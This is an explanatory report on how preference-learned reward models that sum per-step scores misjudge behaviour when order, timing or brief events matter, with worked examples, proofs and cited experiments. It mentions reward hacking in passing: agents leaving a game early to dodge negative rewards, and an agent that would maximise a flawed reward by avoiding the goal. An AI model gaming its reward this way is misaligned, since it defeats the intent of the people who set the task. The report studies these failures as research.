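# How reward models that ignore the order and timing of events misjudge agent behaviour

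## How a reward model turns judgements of clips into scores

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each moment the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) so that it collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, the hard part is deciding what to reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is not clear what formula, computed from the robot's sensors, would reward only the right behaviour.

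A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour to match people's judgements, used when there is no formula for the score. People watch short recordings and say which they prefer, a computer fits the function to their answers, and the agent then trains on the function's scores. The usual reward model scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. People do not judge recordings this way, so the model can rank behaviour differently from the people whose answers it was fitted to.

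### Comparing two clips

Two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari video games.

In their set-up, a person sees two clips, each a one- to two-second stretch of a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. The person can prefer one clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair is left out of the data. Contractors did most of this work. They had a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per pair on average. As the agent continued to train, the contractors received new clips, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to the growing set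 of answers.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained with the benchmark's own reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced more mixed results. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward formula was available, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

In that work, performance fell when the researchers replaced clips with single frames on the robotics tasks, and they estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to make up the difference. On Atari, they found that longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. So the judges were using what came before and after a moment to make sense of it, but the model that learned from their judgements scored each moment separately.

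### From scores to probabilities

Write $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the score that the reward model gives to the state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ at moment $t$. The per-step sum model scores a clip $\sigma$ of $k$ moments by plain addition:

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

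$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap between the scores grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Kaufmann and colleagues explain how the formula can arise from the way a person judges clips. Suppose the person perceives the worth of each clip with some random error and picks whichever seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the probability of each choice matches the formula exactly.

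Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predicted probabilities match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labelled pairs:

$$L=-\sum\big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the clip the person chose, and large when that probability was low.

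In an example with invented numbers, two clips of a walking robot have three moments each. The model currently scores the moments of clip A at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and those of clip B at 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and about 1.31 if the person chooses B.

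Suppose the person chose B because the robot stumbled in the last moment of A. Training now has to lower A's total and raise B's. The label does not identify which moment was at fault, and every moment enters the sum in the same way, so training pushes the scores of all three moments of A down equally. (In a neural network the scores share parameters, so the actual changes will differ somewhat.) Only other comparisons, in which similar early steps occur without a stumble, can correct the scores of the moments that were not at fault. Working out which moments of a clip led to the judgement of the whole is called credit assignment, and the per-step sum model relies on accumulating more comparisons to do it.

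In the example, adding 10 to the score of every moment in both clips does not change the comparison, because the clips are equally long and the comparison depends only on the difference between their totals. Shuffling the three moments of A leaves its total at 1.5, because the order of the state–action pairs does not affect the total as long as each pair keeps its content.

Judges sometimes make mistakes, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This assumption lowers the 73% above to about 71% and keeps any prediction from going above 95%.

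The Bradley–Terry approach, with a clip's score as the sum of its per-step rewards, is still in wide use. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as the prevalent approach. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present the same pair of formulas as the widely used choice, but warn that such models "may not align with reality". Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, say that most of the literature assumes the sum, though they depart from it themselves. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (October 2026) both start from the sum. *OPRIDE* (2026) has a discounted variant, which shrinks the contribution of each later moment by a fixed factor.

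Some criticism of this approach concerns the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that judges are noisy in a particular way, and some concerns scoring a clip by summing the rewards for its steps. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) notes that the noise assumption can be limiting and proposes a noiseless alternative for labels that come from a language model. The Bradley–Terry formula works with any clip score, however it is computed, so the trouble with order and timing comes from the sum.

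### Three assumptions inside the sum

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) identifies two assumptions in the standard model, that the reward is Markovian (it depends only on the current state and action) and that all moments count equally. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges a third, that people care only about the reward within the clip. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

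A Markovian reward depends only on the current recorded state and action. Suppose a kitchen robot salts a soup, then a little later salts it again with the same movement, its arm in the same position over the same pot. Anyone who watched both would reward the first pinch and penalise the second. But if the recorded state holds only the arm and the pot, a Markovian reward has to give both pinches the same score. The judgement depends on a hidden state, which is information about the past that the record omits. The summed score is therefore wrong even if the judge weights every moment equally and cares about nothing outside the clip. For some rankings, there is a proof that no Markovian reward can produce them. Kim and colleagues point out that preference learning is prone to this problem because people see a clip as a video, and earlier events affect how they judge later ones.

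The assumption of equal weighting matters only when the importance of a moment depends on the rest of the clip. If people care a great deal about collisions, the model can give collisions a large negative score without needing a separate weight. But suppose a judge goes by the worst moment, so that one stumble spoils the clip and two more hardly matter, even though the judge's opinion of each stumble stays the same. If a stumble scores −1 and a steady step scores 0, a clip with one stumble totals −1 and a clip with three totals −3. The standard formula then predicts an 88% preference for the first clip, where this judge would call a tie. Kim and colleagues address this with importance weights, which are learned numbers for how much each moment counts in the judgement of the whole clip. The discounting in *OPRIDE* also makes weights unequal, but it fixes them in advance by position, so it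 would not help with the stumbles.

The remaining assumption is that a clip can be judged as if nothing followed it. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which every time step gives a reward of −1, so finishing quickly is best. A two-step clip containing only the best available moves and a two-step clip containing only poor ones both total −2. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer the clip with the good moves, as most people presumably would. In a similar example from Assmus and colleagues, an agent approaching a goal and an agent leaving it may have the same average distance from the goal during the clip, yet an evaluator would prefer the approach. Knox and colleagues therefore add up regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available decisions, while Assmus and colleagues include an estimate of how well the agent will do after the clip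 ends.

Those examples show what the sum of a fixed reward would predict. A reward model that learns from people's labels can instead predict them well by giving a high score to every step towards the goal. Its scores then measure the quality of decisions, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of reading them as ordinary rewards.

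### When the sum is good enough

Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip whose rewards add up to more. We can expect this ideal case essentially when the recorded state already holds everything the person reacts to.

If the state in the soup example also records whether the soup has been salted, the two pinches are no longer identical, and a Markovian reward can score them differently. The same fix works for the judge who goes by the worst moment. If the state records whether the robot has already stumbled in the clip, the first stumble can score −1 and every later one 0, so both clips total −1. Prospects work in much the same way. If the state shows where the goal is, each step can be scored for progress. A designer who knows what people react to can therefore often add it to the state and still score a clip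 by summing its steps. But designers often don't know what people react to, which is why they ask people to judge clips.

This makes the early successes less surprising. The benchmark rewards for the 2017 robotics tasks were built from distances, positions and velocities, which the state records. For Atari, the reward model of Christiano and colleagues read the last four frames instead of one, which gave it a little history. They noted in a footnote that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations and be modelled with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Good results on such tasks are evidence that summing per-step rewards can be adequate, but they are little evidence that it works for tasks such as making soup, where order and timing matter.

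Knox and colleagues identify a case in which the assumption about what lies outside the clip does no harm. If two clips start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and the outcomes of actions don't depend on chance, the sum and regret give the same predictions. Clips of one or two seconds from the middle of an episode rarely meet those conditions.

To save human effort, researchers often label clips with a scripted teacher, a program that applies a fixed reward formula. The program usually adds up the formula's rewards over each clip and prefers the clip with the higher total. All three assumptions then hold by construction, so tests that use these labels are bound to make summing rewards look adequate. Kim and colleagues compared such labels with human ones and found high rates of disagreement on every task they examined. Even a reward model that reproduces a scripted teacher's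 labels perfectly may therefore not have learned how people judge clips.

### Three causes of misjudgement

People and a reward can disagree for three different reasons, which need different fixes. Often the disagreement does not mean that history matters.

1. **Unseen history.** The verdict on a moment depends on what came earlier, and the recorded state does not contain it. The second pinch of salt belongs here. The repair is a richer state, or a history-dependent reward, one that also takes earlier events as input.
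2. **Wrongly spread credit.** The information is there, but the model attaches the verdict to the wrong moments or in the wrong proportions, as with the three stumbles. Judgements about prospects also belong here, because the model has to charge to moments inside the clip a verdict that concerned what would come after it. The repair is a different way of combining the moments.
3. **A concern missing from a hand-written reward.** People care about something, the formula has no term for it, and time has nothing to do with the matter. The repair is to add the term, or to learn the reward from people.

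The last of these causes the most confusion, because researchers often use hand-written rewards as the standard for judging human labels. Kaufmann and colleagues list familiar results of omissions in hand-written rewards, such as agents that leave a game early to avoid negative rewards. Hand-written rewards can also include things that people cannot judge from a video. The standard robotics formulas penalise large torques, which a viewer cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties.

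Suppose people prefer a robot that walks upright, but the formula rewards only speed. People and the formula will disagree, perhaps on most clips. But the robot's posture is visible in a single moment, so an ordinary per-step sum model trained on the people's labels would learn to reward it. The disagreement is a good reason to reject the formula, but not a reason to use a model that reads the whole clip.

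Another problem is not on the list because it affects reward models of every kind. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training pair, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A model can match all the labels by using colour alone, and then score a small red box higher than a large blue one. Reading the clip from beginning to end would not help, because the comparisons don't show whether the box was preferred for its size or its colour.

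The causes can also occur together. A person may dislike the second pinch of salt and also let it outweigh everything else in the clip, in which case giving the model a better memory fixes only part of the error. This report groups later cases by the repair that would make the model's ranking match people's again, whether that is more history, a different division of credit, or a missing term.

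## Rewards that depend on earlier events

In one example, an agent moves around a room containing a key and a treasure. Each step on the treasure earns 1 point, but only if the agent has already touched the key. A person watching a recording can apply this rule, but a reward model that receives only the agent's current position cannot, because its input is the same whether or not the agent has touched the key. This example of the problem of unseen history is simple enough to work out exactly how a model that sums per-step rewards goes wrong.

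### The same steps in a different order

Let $k$ be the model's score for a step on the key and $g$ its score for a step on the treasure. A clip in which the agent touches the key and then the treasure totals $k+g$, and a clip with the reverse order totals $g+k$. The totals are equal whatever the scores are, as they are for any reordering of the same steps, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. Training cannot change that prediction, however many people prefer the first clip.

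Discounting later steps by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 separates the two orders. The total is $k+\gamma g$ for "key, then treasure" and $g+\gamma k$ for the reverse, and the first is larger exactly when $k$ is larger than $g$. So the model can rank "key, then treasure" first only by giving the key a higher reward than the treasure. It then also wrongly ranks two steps on the key above a step on the key followed by a step on the treasure.

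The sum fails on clips with quite different contents as well as on exact reorderings of the same steps. This matters in practice because people rarely compare exact reorderings. The agent has to walk between the two places, and the walk adds its own steps.

### Four clips that no per-step sum can rank

Take four clips of 100 steps each, judged by the same rule.

| Clip | Steps on the key | Steps on the treasure | Steps elsewhere | True worth |
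|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 10, all after the key | 89 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A person who knows the rule prefers B to each of the others. The clips are equally long, so adding a constant to the model's score for every step doesn't change how they compare, and steps elsewhere can be scored 0. The totals are then $60g$ for A, $k+10g$ for B, $5k$ for C and 0 for D.

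The obvious choice, $g=1$ and $k=0$, gives A 60 points and B 10. Raising $k$ to 51 lifts B to 61, above A, but C then gets 255. If $g$ and $k$ are both negative, B can score higher than A and C, but it scores lower than D, where the agent touches nothing.

No other values do better, because B's total is always a weighted average of the other three:

$$R(B)=\tfrac{1}{6}R(A)+\tfrac{1}{5}R(C)+\tfrac{19}{30}R(D)$$

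A sixth of A's treasure steps is 10, a fifth of C's key steps is 1, and the weights add up to 1. The steps elsewhere also match B's, at 89. B's score is therefore a weighted average of the scores of A, C and D, and an average cannot be larger than every number that goes into it. So at least one of A, C and D scores at least as high as B, whatever the values of $k$ and $g$.

Training will still produce a set of scores. Suppose a person compares B with each of the other clips once and chooses B every time. The scores that minimise the cross-entropy loss on these three labels are about −0.42 for a step on the key and −0.04 for a step on the treasure. The totals are roughly −2.3 for A, −0.8 for B, −2.1 for C and 0 for D, and the predicted probabilities that the person chooses B are 82% against A, 78% against C and 31% against D. The model predicts the person's choice correctly for two of the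 three pairs, and a researcher might attribute the third to noisy labels. But an agent would score highest under this reward by avoiding both the key and the treasure. A thousand labels in the same proportions would lead to the same scores. A different mix of comparisons would change them, but the model would always rank at least one of the three pairs wrongly or score it as a tie.

No per-step reward term can express "only after the key" when the record of a step doesn't show whether the agent has the key. Adding a term would therefore not help here, though it would if a hand-written formula had left out something people care about.

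The proof assumes that the clips visit the same positions in the stated proportions. Real clips contain hints about whether the agent has the key, and a neural network that receives exact coordinates can use them. For example, if agents that have collected the key usually enter the treasure area from below, the network can get many comparisons right by giving a high score to the lower edge of that area. It would then misjudge an agent that enters from below without the key.

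### Adding the missing fact to the state

As with the salted soup, we can fix this by adding the missing fact to the state, which here is whether the agent has touched the key. Let $h$ start at 0, become 1 when the agent touches the key, and stay at 1. The model can then give 1 to each treasure step where $h = 1$ and 0 to every other step. Clip B totals 10, and the other three clips each total 0. "Key, then treasure" totals 1, and "treasure, then key" totals 0.

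Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied decision problems in which the reward depends on the full preceding trajectory in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). Early, Bewley and colleagues explain in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) that such a problem becomes an ordinary one if the state includes all the history that affects the reward, but that usually nobody knows in advance what that history is. Methods that learn the extra state from data often rely on a designer to supply statements about the domain, such as "the agent is on the key", and combine them with logical operators for time, such as "at some earlier point".

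Suppose a person labels a short clip that starts after the agent has collected the key. A program that tracks $h$ from the beginning of the episode sets it to 1, but the person sees only the clip, doesn't know about the key, and may judge the treasure steps worthless, which contradicts the state. To match the person's judgements, $h$ has to hold what the person saw or assumed, which may differ from what happened.

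### What Markovian rewards cannot express

The key and treasure illustrate a general limit. Much of reinforcement learning rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether this is true when the reward is Markovian, meaning that the number depends only on the current step. For each of three ways to state a task (as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories), they proved that some tasks have no Markovian reward that expresses them. Comparing clips gives part of a ranking of trajectories, and the ranking of A, B, C and D is one that no Markovian reward can express.

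One published example is an agent on a grid with the task "always move in the same direction". The state records only the agent's square, and the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose some reward made all four policies optimal from every square, meaning that no policy collects more. Each of the four moves is then a best move on every square, because one of the optimal policies makes it there. An agent that goes up on one square and left on the next also makes a best move each time, so zigzagging is optimal too, and the reward cannot favour the straight walks over it.

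Skalse and Abate give the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). Under a Markovian reward, each state has a fixed set of best actions, and the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose from these sets. Any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is therefore also optimal.

Some of the tasks on these lists do not involve memory. In one example from Abel and colleagues, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what they would do in a state the agent never reaches. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* includes the task of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markovian reward makes this the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time. Adding history to the state would not change this, since the same argument applies to the enlarged state.

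Abel and colleagues tested how often a set of acceptable policies can't be expressed by any Markovian reward. They drew random sets of policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markovian reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. They take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases. But people don't choose their preferences at random, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common the problem is in human judgements.

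Their method of checking is useful in its own right. It treats the unknown rewards as variables, writes each required ranking as a linear inequality, and either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none exist. For the four clips, the inequalities are:

$$k-50g>0,\qquad 10g-4k>0,\qquad k+10g>0$$

The first two conditions can both hold only if $g$ is negative, but then $k$ is also negative and the third fails. This check is fast in any finite environment. However, it assumes the ranking is known, and a researcher who collects comparisons has only noisy answers about some of the pairs.

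### When a Markovian reward exists

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences a Markovian reward can represent. They start from four standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity (anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). If preferences satisfy all four, every history has a numerical utility $u$, and the reward for a step can be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. A reward can therefore always represent rational preferences, but in general it depends on everything that has happened.

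For the reward to depend on the latest step alone, the preferences must meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories X and Y, and put the same step $s$ in front of both. The difference in utility between them may shrink by a factor that depends on $s$, but it may not change in any other way:

$$u(s\cdot X)-u(s\cdot Y)=\gamma(s)\,[u(X)-u(Y)],\qquad 0\le\gamma(s)\le 1$$

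The example with the key violates this condition. Let X be ten steps on the treasure and Y ten steps elsewhere. Without the key, both are worth 0, so the difference is 0. If a step on the key comes first, X is worth 10 and Y is still worth 0, so the difference is 10. No factor can scale 0 to 10, so changing the discount can't make a Markovian reward fit these values, even if the discount varies from step to step.

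People's preferences can break the condition without any rule about keys. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1. Someone who dislikes variation in the total strongly enough will want the agent to choose the payment it didn't get the first time. The right choice depends on an earlier event, so a reward based only on the second step cannot produce it.

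The usual reply to these results is that the state was too small. Bowling and colleagues note that a larger state solves the problem in the variance example, where recording the first payment is enough. They also report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022), a follow-up by Abel and others, found a simple way to build a richer state that resolves the 2021 example in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. The same approach works for the walk in a straight line. If the state includes the direction of the first move, a reward of 1 for every later move in that direction makes all straight walks optimal and no others.

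This reply is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the proofs, because they cover what a reward can express only when the state is fixed. If the state included the whole history, any history-dependent reward would become Markovian. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Even with two kinds of step, there are about $10^{30}$ different clips of 100 steps. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards over general histories, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute them. The has-key number works because it compresses all those histories into one bit. The open question for reward models is whether training can find such a compact summary from people's judgements when nobody has written it down.

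### Learning the hidden state from labels

Early and colleagues built reward models to do this. They kept the sum but gave each step's reward an extra input, the hidden state $h$:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

Here $G$ is the score of a whole trajectory of $T$ steps, and $\delta$ is the rule that updates the hidden state after each step. Training must find both $R$ and $\delta$. In the key example, $\delta$ is "switch to 1 on the key, otherwise stay the same". The mathematics is the same whether the hidden state represents something in the environment that the person can see but the record omits, or something in the person, such as a mood that earlier events have changed.

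The formula covers only a hidden state that is changed by events but doesn't influence them. If the treasure were behind a door that the agent couldn't open without the key, the missing fact would affect where the agent can go as well as what its steps are worth. Early and colleagues exclude this harder problem.

The models were tested on five tasks. In four of them, the agent moves around a square room for 100 steps, and the recorded state contains only its position.

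- In Timer, the treasure costs 1 point per step up to step 50 and pays 1 point per step afterwards.
- In Moving, the treasure pays 1 point per step but slides left and right at a constant speed.
- In Key, it pays 1 point per step once the agent has visited the key zone, the same rule as for the four clips.
- In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge level, up to a maximum of 1, and each step on the treasure pays the current charge.

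The fifth task modifies Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent controls a landing craft. The craft must spend 50 steps on the landing pad and then take off and hover, so the missing fact is how long it has already spent on the pad. Adding a clock to the record would make the Timer and Moving tasks Markovian, but in the other three tasks the missing fact depends on what the agent has done.

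The memoryless baseline is a per-step sum model. The other three models use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads the steps in order and updates a small set of numbers called the hidden state. The simplest version reads the whole trajectory and predicts its total reward from the final hidden state. The second predicts a reward at every step and adds the rewards up. The third does the same but also passes the current step directly to the part of the network that predicts the reward, so the hidden state only needs to store information about earlier steps.

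For each of the four room tasks, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories by choosing actions at random, and discarded surplus trajectories of common types to get a varied set. In half of the final set for the Key task, the agent reached the treasure after collecting the key. A program that implemented the full reward rule labelled each trajectory with its exact total reward, and the models were trained on these totals. The table gives the reported mean squared errors on test trajectories for the memoryless baseline and the third LSTM model.

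| Task | Error in the total: memoryless | Error in the total: LSTM | Error per step: memoryless | Error per step: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.605 | 0.217 | 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.24 | 5.307 | 0.068 | 0.026 |
| Key | 7.764 | 0.391 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.783 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.297 | 0.501 | 7.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.37 × 10⁻⁵ |

On Key, the memoryless model's predictions are typically off by about 2.8 points and the LSTM's by about 0.6, based on the square roots of their errors. The gap between the models is widest on Timer, where a single fact decides whether the treasure is good or bad. On Moving, the LSTM is still off by about 2.3 points because it has to track the treasure's exact position from the number of steps alone.

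The Lunar Lander figures deserve less weight. Training often got stuck, so Early and colleagues averaged only the best five of each model's ten runs, chosen by per-step error. The per-step errors of the memoryless model and the LSTM on this task are also too close to tell apart. In addition, the trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward, because random actions would have taken far too long to produce a varied set.

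A low error in the total does not guarantee correct rewards at each step. On Key, the LSTM that predicts only the total had a slightly lower error than the one in the table (0.360 against 0.391), though the difference is well within the margin of error. To get per-step rewards from it, the researchers subtracted its prediction after each step from its prediction after the next. The error in these rewards was hardly lower than the memoryless model's on Key (0.010 against 0.011) and far higher on Timer (101.8 against 0.217). The model's predictions for unfinished trajectories were never checked during training. Such a model can rank whole trajectories well and still be a poor guide for training agents, which learn from rewards for individual steps. Agents did best in these tests with the third LSTM model.

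### What the networks remembered

Early and colleagues limited the hidden state to two numbers so that they could plot it. In the best of their Key models, the points formed separate groups for "has the key" and "does not have the key", so the network had learned to track the key from the totals alone. It had also split each group by the agent's horizontal position, which reflects the two possible starting areas but doesn't affect the reward. In Charger, they could recover the charge level from the two numbers, and the hidden state changed to match when they moved an agent in and out of the charging zone. They chose two numbers because they already knew that two would be enough for these tasks. Someone who works with human judgements doesn't know how many are enough, and a hidden state that is too small would lose part of the history.

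A smaller test isolates the effect of how events are recorded. Each sequence has 10 to 20 items, and an item's value counts only while a switch is on. In one version, the record gives the switch's position, and the memoryless model does well. In the other, the record shows only when someone pressed the switch, so a model has to keep track of whether it is on, and the memoryless model fails. The rule is essentially the same in both versions, but the second is non-Markovian because its record leaves out the switch's position.

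To test how label errors affect the results, Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories in the four room tasks, raising the share of swapped labels from zero to half. Except for the per-step error on Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the third LSTM model did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. This is encouraging, but random errors are less harmful than consistent ones. If a person consistently fails to notice the key, the resulting errors will all be in the same direction, and a network could learn the mistake as if it were the rule.

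The larger reservation is that the labels came from a scripted teacher rather than from people. Such teachers usually favour models that sum per-step rewards, but this one's rules depended on history by design, so the memoryless model was bound to fail. The experiments are good evidence that a recurrent network can learn a hidden rule from labels on whole trajectories, but they don't show whether people judge by such rules.

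The labels also contained much more information than people's answers usually do. An exact total of 10 on Key shows that the agent spent ten steps on the treasure after finding the key, whereas a comparison shows only which of two clips is better. Early and colleagues acknowledge this, and that people would label far fewer trajectories. They suggest gymnastics scoring as a realistic use, where a routine chains several moves together and judges recognise a completed move even though its start and end are hard to define.

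### The double backflip

Kim and colleagues used human comparisons to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to turn over more than once in each jump. They argue that this is harder than the single backflip taught by Christiano and colleagues, because the reward has to take the number of rotations into account. Their model, the Preference Transformer, takes the clip up to the current moment as input. With it, the robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons, collected in three rounds of 100. An agent trained on a Markovian reward did not learn it. They also show a triple backflip on video.

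This is the closest example here to a test of hidden history with real people, but it is only a demonstration, since Kim and colleagues give no success rate or score for either agent. The Preference Transformer differs from the Markovian reward model in memory, but it also learns importance weights, so the Markovian reward's failure could have several causes.

A Markovian reward could in principle tell one flip from two if the simulator lets the torso's angle accumulate, so that it reads 360 degrees after one full turn and 720 after two. The current state then shows how many rotations have happened, at least since the start of the episode. If the simulator instead resets the angle after each turn, the count is a hidden state, like the key. Kim and colleagues do not say which kind of angle their Hopper recorded.

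Even with an angle that resets, a Markovian reward might produce a double backflip without being able to recognise a completed one. If the state includes the torso's height and rotation speed, a high score for spinning quickly backwards while high off the ground would encourage the robot to fit more turns into each jump. To test whether missing history caused the earlier failure, researchers could add a count of rotations since take-off to the state and retrain the Markovian model on the same 300 comparisons. If the robot then learned the double backflip, missing history would be the likely cause.

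## A brief critical event in a long clip

The memoryless models in the key example failed because they lacked information about the past. The problem is different when a robot falls over, because a single frame, and usually the recorded state, shows that it is on the ground. But the fall may last only a few steps of a long clip. A person may judge the whole clip by those steps, and the label doesn't record which ones they were.

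### How one label spreads over a clip

Suppose a person prefers clip B to clip A, and the model gave that answer a probability of $P$. The loss on the pair is $-\log P$. It depends on the scores only through the difference between the totals, $R(B)-R(A)$, and its derivative with respect to that difference is $-(1-P)$. Each step of B adds its score to the difference and each step of A subtracts its score, so

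$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t}=-(1-P)\ \text{ for every step of B},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t}=1-P\ \text{ for every step of A}$$

To lower the loss, training raises the score of every step in B and lowers the score of every step in A by the same amount. This amount is proportional to $1-P$, the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, and doesn't depend on a step's position or content. If a two-step fall decided the judgement of a 100-step clip, the fall receives 2% of the total adjustment and the other 98 steps receive 98%. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about a clip with two actions, where the standard model credits both equally and so overrates the first.

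Equal pushes tend to produce flat rewards. The two clips' totals must differ by 3 for the model to predict a preference with about 95% probability. It can reach that difference by lowering two fallen steps by 1.5 each or all 100 steps by 0.03 each, and equal pushes lead to the second solution. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards that a standard model learned for a robot arm closing a box and found them almost flat within each clip. They attribute this to the loss no longer pushing two clips apart once the preferred one has the higher total. The push actually only weakens, from 0.5 when the totals are equal to about 0.05 when they differ by 3, but in a long clip tiny changes to each step are enough to produce that difference.

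### How varied comparisons isolate the event

A neural network gives similar scores to similar steps, so the pushes on similar steps add up. Suppose there are only three kinds of step (walking straight, turning left and lying fallen) and the model starts by scoring them all at 0. In one comparison, a person prefers 100 steps of walking straight to a clip with 98 left-turning steps and 2 fallen ones. In another, the person prefers 100 left-turning steps to a clip with 98 steps of walking straight and 2 fallen ones. Each step receives a push of 0.5, which gives these totals for each kind:

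| Comparison | Walking straight | Turning left | Lying fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight preferred to left with a fall | +50 | −49 | −1 |
| Left preferred to straight with a fall | −49 | +50 | −1 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 | −2 |

From the first comparison alone, the model would learn mostly that turning left is bad. The second comparison cancels nearly all of that effect, and the fall is the only kind of step whose score both comparisons lower. If training continues on the two pairs, walking straight and turning left keep equal scores, and only the gap between their score and the fall's grows.

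Real states differ in far more than three ways, so ruling out the coincidental differences takes many more than two comparisons. The problem with a brief event is therefore partly a shortage of data. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, say that a large enough set of labels would lead to a reward that matches people's preferences everywhere. With too few labels, many different rewards fit, and training settles on one arbitrarily. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, illustrate this with four pairs of five-step clips that have identical totals but quite different scores for individual steps, so one label fits all four pairs equally well.

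The same principle works with totals instead of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) estimates the reward of each state and action from each trajectory's total reward and a record of what it visited. It uses least squares, which finds the rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals. As with comparisons, this can separate two kinds of step only if their proportions vary across trajectories. If a left turn appears in every clip with a fall and in no other clip, more labels won't separate the two, just as they wouldn't separate the toy box's colour from its size.

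Longer clips make the search harder. Taranovic and colleagues varied clip length in simulated robot-arm tasks, using more comparisons for shorter clips so that each model trained on roughly the same number of steps. When agents then learned from the models' scores for single steps, their performance dropped sharply as soon as clips were longer than one step, and most of the loss had occurred by a length of about 16. However, Taranovic and colleagues note that one-step clips give a judge too little context. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses comparisons of full trajectories, which makes credit assignment harder but should bring its simulated labels closer to human ones.

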